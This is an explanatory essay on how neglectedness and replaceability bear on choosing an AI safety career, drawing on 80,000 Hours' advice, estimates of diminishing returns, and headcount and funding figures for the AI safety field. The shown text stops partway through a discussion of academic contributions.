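# Neglectedness and replaceability in choosing an AI safety career

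## Where the two questions came from

Neglectedness and replaceability are two considerations people weigh when choosing a career for the good it will do. A problem is neglected to the extent that few people and little money already go to it, relative to its size. A person is replaceable in a particular job to the extent that the employer's second choice would achieve the same result. Both considerations come up often in advice about AI safety work, which is paid or full-time work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through technical research, policy, operations or communication.

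Suppose Ruth, a software engineer at a hospital, sees an opening at a small nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Neglectedness is about how many people already do this work. If hardly anyone does, many useful tests remain undone, and another engineer can soon pick up something valuable. If the field is full, somebody has probably taken the best work already, and Ruth might do more good on a different problem. Replaceability depends on who else applied for the job. If the runner-up is nearly as good as Ruth, the nonprofit will run nearly the same tests without her, but if no other applicant is worth hiring, the job stays unfilled and nobody runs them.

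Ruth will also want to know whether she would be any good at it. Advisers call this personal fit, meaning how well a particular person would perform in a particular job compared with others who do it, though usage varies a little. *Personal fit*, a topic page by the careers research and advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes it as "your chance of excelling in a particular job", with no mention of other people. In a May 2026 interview for *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd defined fit as how good you will be compared to other people. By that definition, fit and replaceability overlap, since someone much better than the other applicants is also hard to replace.

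Both questions build on two other ideas, counterfactual impact and marginal impact. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay by a job applicant, uses the term tangible impact for the good or harm a worker does directly. The two can differ widely. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a charity fundraiser who brings in £1,000. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income from year to year, so the £1,000 would probably have gone to another charity, and the fundraiser does good only if her charity is the more cost-effective one. Marginal impact is the good that one more person or dollar does, on top of what others already put in.

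### Comparing problems

Neglectedness entered career advice from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. To compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and engineered pandemics, its members came to score each one on importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort produces) and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns, where each added person or dollar achieves less than the one before. A formula combines the three scores, but the intuition behind neglectedness is older and simpler. People tend to do the most useful things first, so those who join later are left with less useful things to do.

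AI was an early application of the neglectedness question. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that one of 80,000 Hours' most important pieces of advice is to work on problems that are "big, neglected and potentially solvable", and that around 2014 the dangers of AI looked very neglected. He recalled that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had likened worry about an AI takeover to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and said that many people in the field then shared this attitude. In 2016, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Todd wrote a short call for more people to work on AI. He now says his argument was that there was a trend, the stakes were huge if it continued, and hardly anyone was paying attention; it did not depend on a date for human-level AI. The claim that hardly anyone was paying attention described the field in the mid-2010s, so anyone choosing a job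 today needs to check whether it still holds.

### The surgeon and the doctors

Replaceability has a more local origin. In 2010, Todd and other Oxford students gave a first talk on career choice to about two dozen people, and the organisation grew out of it. One of its main early ideas was that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations probably saves far fewer than 100 lives. If she had not taken the post, someone else probably would have, and most of her patients would have lived anyway.

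Jeff Kaufman, a writer in the same movement, told the story with larger numbers in *Replaceability* (2012). His surgeon does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in total. A donor would have needed to give $200,000 a year for forty years to save as many people through the charity that the evaluator GiveWell then ranked first. Kaufman then supposes that the surgeon retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat more, the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have operated on.

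An early 80,000 Hours blog post, *Just what is making a difference*, reached the strongest conclusion anyone drew from this. It argued that most people would make "almost zero" difference by entering a career with an ethical reputation, because competition for these jobs is fierce and the person who would take your place is almost as good as you. The post made an exception for people with special talent, using the example of a car crash in which you and your mother are injured. You come round, push the paramedics aside to treat her, and save her life but leave her with permanent spine damage. The paramedics are hard to replace, but the post argued that most applicants for charity jobs are not. 80,000 Hours has since marked the post as out of date.

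The organisation also had a quantitative study by Greg Lewis, a doctor in Britain who wanted to know how many lives he would save in his career. An early version on his own site, *How many lives does a doctor save?* (2015), distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. Diminishing returns means that if there is one fewer doctor, the others take over her most valuable tasks and drop the least valuable of their own. Replaceability means that if one person decides against medicine, another becomes a doctor instead.

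The later version, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and Lewis counts 30 DALYs as one life. He first divides medicine's total contribution to longer and healthier lives by the number of doctors, then corrects this average step by step.

| Step in Lewis's estimate | DALYs averted per career | Lives saved |
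|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of a UK doctor | 2,100 | about 70 |
| One more doctor where there are already 300 per 100,000 people | 200 | about 7 |
| The same, after allowing for wealth, education and other causes of good health | about 100 | a few |
| The same, after allowing for other health workers and fixed medical-school places | about 40 | one or two |

The second row comes from a curve fitted to data on many countries. Ill health falls steeply as a country goes from no doctors to about 50 per 100,000 people and then levels off, so going from 300 doctors to 301 lowers the yearly burden by only 5 DALYs, from 26,678 to 26,673 per 100,000 people. Over forty years, that adds up to 200 DALYs. Only the last row accounts for the fixed number of medical-school places. If one person doesn't apply, the school admits someone else, so an applicant contributes by competing, which makes the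 class of future doctors slightly better. Lewis divides by "at least two" to account for this, and by at least two again because nurses, technicians and others share the credit.

Replaceability therefore explains rather little in its own best-known worked example. The drop from seventy lives to seven comes entirely from diminishing returns, because British medicine is not neglected. The figures are also uncertain. Once Lewis controlled for the other causes of good health, the link between doctors and health was no longer statistically significant. He used it anyway, but expected the true effect to be lower still. Todd gave a somewhat higher figure, about one life for every ten years of work, on the EconTalk episode *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), and called it uncertain to within an order of magnitude. Lewis also cautions that the whole method assumes nobody else changes their plans.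 If all the would-be doctors in Britain read his articles and chose another career, an additional doctor would soon be worth a great deal.

### An argument for earning money

In the early years, the practical use of these ideas was to argue for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Lewis's figures for his first year as a doctor show the appeal. He guessed that his work averted 2.5 DALYs, or about a tenth of a life. He also gave away about £10,000 that year, half of it to global health charities, and at $5,000 per life that half saved roughly 1.6 lives.

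William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and another founder of 80,000 Hours, supplied the academic version. MacAskill (2011), in *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers*, had already argued that a professional philanthropist can often do far more good than a charity worker. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, then gave four reasons, using the example of Sophie, a graduate who can either work for a charity at $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two thirds of it. First, her donations could pay for two charity workers. Second, they could go to the best charity, whereas a job ties her to whichever charity hires her. Third, she could redirect the money if she changed her mind about which cause mattered most. Fourth, the charity could hire someone else to do her work, but whoever took the higher-paid job instead of her would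 donate very little. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, her working there saves only one extra life a week.

MacAskill's "conservative" estimate was that Sophie would do 40 times as much good by donating. He got 40 by multiplying two for the number of workers she could fund, ten for picking a better charity, and two for replaceability, assuming half the benefit of her charity job would happen anyway. That assumption is much milder than nine lives out of ten, and it makes replaceability one of the smaller factors, though many readers remember it as the subject of the argument. In a footnote, he granted that the real chain of replacements could be considerably more complex.

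### The article of July 2015

In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with her immediate replacement. He objected that the replacement leaves behind another job or another search, which sets off a chain of moves. Others in the movement also wrote about replaceability, including Paul Christiano and Ben Kuhn in essays from 2013 and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan in an economic analysis from 2014. Their pieces are on a replaceability reading list on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

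80,000 Hours published its correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, on 27 July 2015. Todd still thought the surgeon argument was a good one, but he rejected two inferences that people kept drawing from it: that the harm done in a bad job does not count because someone else would do it, and that the good done in a high-impact nonprofit does not count for the same reason. The argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large benefit is still large. He gave three reasons why the size of the reduction is hard to know: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who would otherwise have had the job is free to do useful work elsewhere.

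Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had at times presented "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability", including the suggestion that direct impact is typically near zero. It had also used that view as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and had been slow to correct people who overemphasised the idea. He worried that "some people may have been excessively discouraged from taking jobs in high-impact organisations", including 80,000 Hours itself, and he and his colleagues apologised for this. He still defended replaceability as an argument for earning to give, but only as "a relatively weak argument".

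Instead of the simple rule, he suggested two approaches. One is to research the particular case, such as by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you. The other is to rely on more reliable considerations: whether the organisation does high-impact work, whether the job builds skills and connections, and whether you fit it well. He added that someone who fits the job well is probably not especially replaceable.

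### The advice today

80,000 Hours still uses counterfactual reasoning, and its standing article on the subject opens with a new version of the accident and the paramedics. The early post told readers that they were probably replaceable, but the main implication in the article is "to focus on more neglected issues, career paths and strategies", because in a crowded area someone else would more likely have done the same thing soon afterwards. On replaceability, 80,000 Hours advises looking for a role with better personal fit, since then "you'll be more productive than the person who would have replaced you". It adds that a job can sometimes be worth taking even without that advantage, if it frees the other candidate to do something else.

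The main 80,000 Hours career guide follows the same order, with choosing a problem in Part 4 and finding the right career for oneself in Part 10. Todd described the sequence on EconTalk in May 2026, the month his rewritten book *80,000 Hours* came out. He advised people to look for problems that are big and neglected, draw up a short list of options that would be fulfilling and good for the world, and then choose the one they will be best at. Neglectedness is an explicit part of the first step, while replaceability comes in only as part of fit.

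Replaceability still appears in the examples, though. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, Part 6 of the guide, gives more credit for the end of smallpox to Viktor Zhdanov, who lobbied the World Health Organization to begin the eradication campaign, than to Donald Henderson, who ran it. The campaign would probably have succeeded under another leader, but without Zhdanov it would have started much later, if at all. The same chapter demotes earning to give to "mostly" a baseline that most readers can improve on, and says that many organisations lack talent rather than money.

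*The career and the community* (2019) describes how effective altruism's message changed from a shortage of funds to a shortage of talent. It reports that talented people, especially recent graduates, believed the new message, could not find jobs in the movement and grew disillusioned. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* cites a survey in which 688 people hoped for a career in an effective-altruist nonprofit and 207 already worked at an organisation in the movement. This suggests there are many more job seekers than posts, although not everyone who hopes for such a career applies for one.

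The same disagreement continues among advisers in AI safety. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo, a researcher in the field, tells newcomers to choose between kinds of work primarily on personal fit, meaning what they are really good at and really enjoy. Those who agree with him add that performance varies so much between people, and good people are so hard to hire, that someone like Ruth should give little weight to the size of the field or to who would be hired in her place. Others look at the number of applicants per post and conclude that, for most applicants, the two questions determine whether changing careers does any good at all.

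## When fewer people on a problem means more impact for one more

The advice to work on neglected problems rests on a formula with three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the original framework to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours then made it quantitative, with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The three factors are:

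- Scale: the good done for each percent of the problem that people solve.
- Solvability: the percentage of the problem they solve for each percent by which resources grow.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one extra person, or one extra dollar, increases resources.

Their product is the quantity a career changer wants to know:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

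Suppose solving 1 percent of a disease saves 1,000 lives, and 1 percent more resources solves another 0.02 percent of it. If 100 people already work on the disease, a newcomer increases resources by 1 percent and saves 20 lives. If 1,000 people already work on it, the newcomer increases resources by 0.1 percent and saves two lives.

Cancelling the terms is just algebra and does not show that small fields are better. The newcomer's contribution fell from 20 lives to two because solvability stayed the same while the field grew. This is a large assumption, since it means that ten extra people in a field of 100 achieve as much as a hundred extra people in a field of 1,000. If every worker achieved the same amount no matter how many came before, 1 percent more resources would solve ten times as much in the larger field. The higher solvability would then exactly offset the lower neglectedness,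 so neglectedness matters only to the extent that returns diminish.

80,000 Hours defines a problem's solvability as the share of it that doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) introduced this definition to replace a qualitative score. The definition doesn't work when nobody is working on a problem, because doubling zero resources adds none. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

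### A field that grows tenfold

If a field grows from 100 to 1,000 equally capable people, how much less one more person adds depends on how total progress scales with headcount. If progress is logarithmic, a × ln(N) for N people, every doubling of the field adds the same amount, so going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more person adds about a/N, which is a tenth as much in the larger field. If progress follows the square root of headcount, b × √N, one more person adds about b/(2√N), and the same growth divides a newcomer's value by √10, or a little over three.

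On an S-shaped curve, progress is slow at first, then speeds up, and slows again as the problem nears a solution. In the early part, each newcomer achieves more than the one before. The table compares the value of one more person on the three curves, scaled to equal 1 at a headcount of 100. Its last column uses a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, in which total progress at headcount N is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−(N − 2,000)/500)).

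| People in the field | Logarithm | Square root | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 11.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

In this example, one more person adds almost five times as much value at 1,000 people as at 100, but less at 4,000 than at 100. Knowing that a field follows an S-curve doesn't help a newcomer much unless they also know how far along the curve the field is.

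### How fast returns diminish in practice

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, and its scoring system assumes they do. It gives a problem with 100 full-time staff 8 points for neglectedness and one with 1,000 staff 6 points, where two points stand for a factor of ten. It treats a gap of three points or less between two problems' total scores as a close call and has reasonable confidence in a comparison when the gap is at least four, so this difference in neglectedness would not be enough on its own.

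Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher in Oxford, made a fuller case for the logarithm in *Part 4* of a series on research priorities (Cotton-Barratt 2015). He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. His theoretical argument starts from a field in which the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. In this field, about as many problems take one to ten days as take ten to a hundred. If people solve the easiest first, each group yields about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

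The result does not depend much on people knowing which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, everyone works on 100 problems in parallel, each 5 percent harder than the last. After 1,000 units of effort, further work is worth about a quarter as much as it was after 200, while under logarithmic returns it would be worth a fifth as much.

If returns are logarithmic, results should grow linearly when spending grows exponentially, and Cotton-Barratt points to cases where this happened. US drug approvals fit this pattern, though he acknowledges that it is unclear whether running out of easy discoveries fully explains it. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries.

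Whether returns diminish depends on what one counts as progress. Cotton-Barratt reads Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as another case of logarithmic returns. Chipmakers need about 18 times as many researchers to achieve a doubling as they did in the early 1970s, so returns measured in doublings have fallen steeply. But a doubling now adds so many transistors that each researcher accounts for tens of thousands of times more of them than before. For someone who wants to save lives, the absolute number, rather than the proportional gain, is usually what matters.

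Cotton-Barratt expects his law to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and wherever one discovery is far larger than all the others. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. It is uncertain how well a count of good contributors measures progress. Still, many neglected fields are also young, and if progress in them follows the square root, a tenfold increase in people divides the value of adding one more by about three.

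In 2021 Open Philanthropy used an even gentler curve to model the returns to GiveWell's spending, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. Its exponent was 0.375, which means that a tenfold increase in spending divides the value of an extra dollar by about 2.4. The square root has an exponent of 0.5 and the logarithm an exponent of 1. The essay derives the exponent from the supply of opportunities. Suppose a funder starts accepting work that is a tenth as cost-effective as before. If returns are logarithmic, it can now spend ten times as much. With the square root it can spend a hundred times as much, and with the exponent of 0.375 about 460 times. A field can therefore grow a great deal without becoming a bad choice, provided it has plenty of work that is only somewhat worse than the best. In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt thought that something like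 this might be right for research funding, since there is a lot of mediocre research to pay for, but he still leaned towards his own model for important breakthroughs.

### Comparing different fields

These calculations compare a field with itself at different sizes, but someone choosing a career compares different fields. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* describes headcount, which it calls crowdedness, as a position on a curve. If two problems have the same curve, the more crowded one is a worse choice for the next person, but it may be a better choice if the curves differ. Suppose 1,000 people work on one problem and 100 on another, both with logarithmic returns, and solving a given share of the first does 30 times as much good. An extra person then does three times as much good on the more crowded problem as on the other.

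The formula allows for this through its scale and solvability terms, but a newcomer has to guess those terms, and the people already in the field may have guessed better. If everyone else shared your values, knew the facts and went wherever one more person would do the most good, they would keep moving until an extra person was equally useful in every occupied field. Those fields would still differ in size, but you couldn't use size to choose among them. The empty fields would be the worst choice, because everyone would have had a good reason to stay out.

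Nobody thinks this holds completely, but it plausibly holds in part. Suppose two fields look equally promising to you, one with 100 people and the other with 1,000, and returns in both are logarithmic. If the difference in size is an accident, one more person would achieve ten times as much in the small field. If the large field drew more people partly because its problem really is three times as promising, the advantage shrinks to a little over three times.

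80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that bad reasons are common because society is far from efficient at doing good. An especially important one is that other people don't value the outcome. If you care about something ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect working on it to achieve about ten times as much by your own standards. 80,000 Hours applies this to the interests of future generations, and it could also apply to those of animals or people in distant countries.

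People may neglect a problem because nobody can solve it, which is a good reason to stay away from it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent its physical causes, in part because many scientists think the task is very hard. If forecasting and better decision-making in institutions also get little effort, the reason may be difficulty rather than indifference, since governments and companies would gain a great deal from progress on either.

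The formula can also account for problems that are neglected because they are intractable, since these should get low solvability scores. But 80,000 Hours calls solvability the hardest of the three factors to assess, because it requires predicting the future rather than measuring the present. In one early set of its scores, solvability hardly varied between problems, so the ranking depended much more on differences in neglectedness. If people often avoid problems because they are hard, neglected problems should on average have scored lower on solvability.

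### Set-up costs and thresholds

A problem can also be too neglected. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding animal-welfare issues that almost nobody was working on, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. He first saw this neglect as an advantage, but later decided it was also a drawback. A pioneer has no earlier research to learn from and no mentors, may have to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and has to interest supporters in a problem they have never heard of. On an established problem, other people have already dealt with these difficulties.

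Šimčikas considers this a minor argument, because the first person to look into a problem also finds out whether it deserves more attention. Some skills also carry over, so campaigners who have lobbied legislators about farm animals could lobby them about baitfish, though pressure on companies works less well when their customers don't care. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. A charity's fifth employee can easily be worth more than its fourth if she takes over the accounts and lets the others do what they are good at. Someone who would be alone on a problem for years should worry more about the effort of getting started than someone who expects colleagues to follow.

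Donny Feng goes further in an EA Forum essay, arguing that most real efforts follow an S-curve. Feng thinks returns diminish reliably only where each piece of work is independent of the others, as with bed nets against malaria. Elsewhere, high fixed costs, learning and network effects can make later contributions more valuable than earlier ones. Feng's main example is solar power, which supplies only about 7 percent of the world's electricity even though investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Further investment lowers solar's cost and builds up the grid and storage around it.

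The solar example is weaker than it looks. Manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, and Cotton-Barratt uses this pattern as evidence for logarithmic returns. A dollar buys more solar panels than it used to, but the industry learns less from making them because they are a smaller share of all the panels it has ever made. Governments and private investors also already spend so much on solar that they might well have paid for the next solar farm anyway.

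A different difficulty arises when work achieves nothing until it passes a threshold. Half a vaccine protects nobody, and a bill that falls one vote short changes no law. In such cases the easy early work is worth no more than the hard work at the end, because success requires both. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Antonin Broi argues on these grounds that effective altruists' research on changing institutions relies too readily on diminishing returns and low-hanging fruit. Côté and Steuwer (2022) raise a related objection, which they call the problem of marginalism, in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They argue that the movement's methods for assessing charities rest on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts.

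Uncertainty somewhat weakens this objection. Suppose a vaccine will need between 10 and 100,000 person-years of research, and each of the four tenfold ranges is equally likely to contain the true figure. Going from 10 person-years to 100 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 25 points but takes ten times as much work. Although the vaccine is all or nothing, the expected returns are logarithmic. Broi makes a similar point about donations to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Nobody knew how much money would decide the election, so a donor could only consider how much a gift would change the odds.

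The objection is stronger when people can see the threshold. A campaign that has 49 of the 51 votes it needs may be the best place for one more lobbyist, however crowded it is. Political movements may also become more effective as they grow, because each new supporter makes it easier for others to join. The campaign that ended slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 depended on a broad coalition, but we can't infer from this how much difference one more person made.

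### Looking at the work itself

In conversation, people often reduce the formula to a single remark, as when someone suggests working on climate change and is told that it isn't very neglected. Critics within effective altruism accept that the idea helps narrow down thousands of possible problems, but object to using it to reject a particular project. Once you can see the available work, they argue, you should ask how much good more of it would do. The formula replaces this question with two others that may be just as hard. It also counts money that other people spend badly. A list of 76 animal charities based in Britain included only four that seemed to focus on factory farming, so the rest do little to crowd out work on it.

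Crowded fields contain excellent opportunities. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy still found work worth funding in computational protein design, and that work went on to win a Nobel Prize. Defenders of neglectedness reply that such successes support their view. They argue that every neglected topic is part of some larger field that is not neglected, and that Open Philanthropy did well because it found a neglected topic within a crowded field.

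If this reply is right, a headcount is useful only if it counts the right people, and the choice of whom to count is easy to abuse. 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. For example, "combating malaria" will rank above "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Anyone who narrows the definition to get a smaller headcount also has to lower the estimate of how much good solving the problem would do.

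Looking only at the work itself can also miss what other people are about to do. If several think tanks already plan to run the same opinion poll, paying for another adds little, however useful the poll may be. The number of people working in an area gives a rough idea of how likely someone else is to step in. Ruth, the hospital engineer considering a job in AI testing, can also estimate that number in an afternoon, whereas she may need months to judge which missing tests matter. The count is a reasonable guide for her until people in the field can show her what they would do with another engineer.

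### Donations and careers

Some critics think neglectedness should guide donors but not people choosing careers. A donation adds to existing spending, whereas a person in the right job can change how that money is used, and a bigger budget gives them more to improve. California's state budget for 2021–22 was $262.5 billion, while GiveWell directed $172 million to charities in 2019, less than 0.07 percent as much. *The career and the community* gives the example of senior executives at the World Bank, who can influence the priorities of whole governments. *The case against "EA cause areas"* adds that people who think explicitly about impact are rare in most fields and could multiply the value of the resources already there.

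Suppose an official influences 0.1 percent of a $10 billion annual budget and makes that share 10 percent more effective. The improvement is worth as much as spending an extra $1 million a year on the same programmes. If the budget were ten times as large, the same influence would be worth $10 million a year.

But this assumes that the official's share stays the same as the budget grows. An agency with ten times the money may have ten times the staff, so each person would influence no more money than before. The number of people already trying to improve the spending also matters, because the first reformers will fix the most obvious waste. Neglectedness still counts, but it depends on how many people have a similar aim and similar influence, and that number may be tiny in an enormous bureaucracy. The calculation should also include the odds of reaching such a position. *The career and the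 community* itself acknowledges that it is hard to tell any given student to gamble a career on becoming a World Bank executive.

Donors can do more than add resources. They can pay for lobbying that redirects public money, and Feng notes that a gift to an obscure area may draw in other donors. They can also achieve less than a headcount or budget figure would suggest. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears split the effect of a donation into three factors: how much good more of the charity's activity does, how much more activity a larger budget allows, and how much the donation enlarges the budget. They warn that the last factor may be a "hidden zero". For example, if a large funder tops up whatever a charity fails to raise, a small donor only saves the funder money. The important distinction is between adding resources and redirecting them, and both donors and workers can do either.

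Money and people also differ in a way that bears more directly on career choice. Feng points out that money moves quickly from one use to another, while skills vary and take years to develop, so a well-funded field can still lack the people it needs. A simple model from economics treats a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times headcount. If funding quadruples and headcount stays the same, a new recruit adds twice as much to effective resources. But those resources have also doubled, so under logarithmic returns each added unit achieves half as much, and the recruit has the same impact as before.

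In this model, job seekers facing logarithmic returns should judge how crowded a problem is by the number of people working on it and ignore its funding. 80,000 Hours instead advises scoring a problem on whichever input makes it look most crowded. On its scale, a problem with $1 billion a year and 1,000 staff would score as if 10,000 people worked on it, so a new recruit would look a tenth as valuable as the model implies. Counting people can also mislead if it lumps different jobs together, because a field with hundreds of researchers may still have nobody who can run a payroll.

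## How crowded AI safety work is, and in which jobs

For several years, a main argument for working in AI safety was that hardly anyone else did. Around 2022, one writer in effective altruism urged the movement's early-career members to try technical safety research for at least a few months. Only 100 to 200 people were doing it full time, and he expected the number to stay below 1,000 for the next few years. He reasoned that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, so people should first try the one that would be most valuable if they turned out to be very good at it, and move to the next most valuable only on good evidence. He also thought newcomers overestimated the competition because the few existing safety researchers were unusually visible in the movement.

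A reader replied that AI policy research was extremely neglected too, and he toned down some of his claims. In May 2023 he withdrew the conclusion. He now thought most early-career people in the movement should try to contribute to AI governance, through research, policy work or advocacy, unless they had exceptional talent for technical research or were a very good fit for something else. His main reason was tractability, not crowding. Governance had come to seem more tractable to him, and alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) less so. His forecast of the headcount held up, but he no longer thought a low headcount was enough to decide which field people should enter.

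Estimates of how much good a safety career does also depend on the size of the field. One person considering the career made a table of its expected value under different beliefs about AI. Part of the calculation divided the chance that safety researchers avert a disaster, 10 percent in some scenarios, by the number of researchers, so with 1,000 researchers each gets credit for 0.01 percentage points. A commenter objected that this is an average and that one more person adds less, since 500 researchers would probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would. The table's author then added a correction based on how much of the benefit would remain if the field were half the size.

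An additional researcher can add much less than the average one. Suppose 500 researchers would have an 8 percent chance of averting the disaster and 1,000 would have a 10 percent chance, with each new researcher adding a fixed percentage less than the one before. The first 1,000 then add an average of 0.01 percentage points each, while the next researcher adds about 0.0018, less than a fifth as much.

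Even so, safety work came out ahead in the table under almost any combination of beliefs, largely because the table counted the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The estimate could fall tenfold or more and the career would still look very valuable. But the table can't help anyone choose between AI safety and, say, preventing engineered pandemics, because both could affect the same future.

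### How many people there are

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate comes from lists of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find the organisations, then estimated each one's full-time safety staff from its website. In 2022, the same person counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

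Technical staff doubled in three years. A curve fitted to data from 2010 to 2025 gives a slower long-run growth rate of 21 percent a year. The 2022 version of the curve predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, but the new list has 620.

The count of non-technical staff rose about fivefold, from 100 to 489 on the 2025 list, but some of the increase probably reflects better counting. About 250 of the 489 work at organisations founded before 2022, so unless those organisations grew very quickly, the earlier count missed many people. Some of the growth is real, since the number of researchers who list AI governance as a speciality on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300.

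Capabilities work, which aims to make AI more powerful, has probably grown faster. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years. One reader of the headcount estimated from this that capabilities work is growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If it grows by 35 percent a year and technical safety research by 21 percent, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher will halve in a little over six years.

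AI safety can therefore become more crowded while falling further behind. The absolute number matters more to a newcomer if safety researchers mostly work through a fixed list of problems, while the ratio matters more if each new generation of AI systems brings new ones.

A field can also grow and still be too small. If AI is ten times as big a problem as engineered pandemics and returns are logarithmic, AI would justify ten times as many people.

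Funding estimates are much less reliable. An early tally put AI safety spending at $9.09 million, leaving out people who worked on related topics such as transparency for other reasons. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives $110 million to $130 million for philanthropic funding in 2024. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a similar wiki, estimates all safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in capabilities at more than $100 billion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 100 or 150. But *Safety Research & Resources*, on the same wiki, gives a spending ratio of 1 to 10,000. Different definitions of safety spending could explain a gap that large, so none of these figures should carry much weight in a career decision.

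### Whom to count

The figure of 1,100 is a count of people at organisations known for AI safety, and it has errors in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 on the list. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also seems to leave out many Chinese groups.

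Company safety teams are harder to count because the companies don't publish figures. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is about 28 other employees for every safety worker, though the others include lawyers and salespeople as well as people working on capabilities.

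Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety that included security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the figures were too low, but declined to provide their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

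The September 2025 lists have only 105 people at these companies, including 40 at Anthropic and none at xAI. Using Glass.ai's count instead would raise the total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Under logarithmic returns, one more person would then be about a fifth less valuable, a modest change given how uncertain everything else is.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at the companies' research output instead of their staff. On this measure, OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving, while Google DeepMind is improving slightly. The companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the ranking is uncertain.

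Academics could change the total much more. Around 2020, one researcher argued that they contribute at least roughly as much to AI safety as the people who work on it explicitly. The estimate starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then works out what share of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (share on capabilities × overlap with short-term safety + share on short-term safety) × overlap of short-term with long-term safety

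Research on robustness, for example, often overlaps with work to make AI more useful. A system that fails when its input is slightly noisy is both unsafe and less useful, so people who don't care about catastrophic risks still have reason to fix it.

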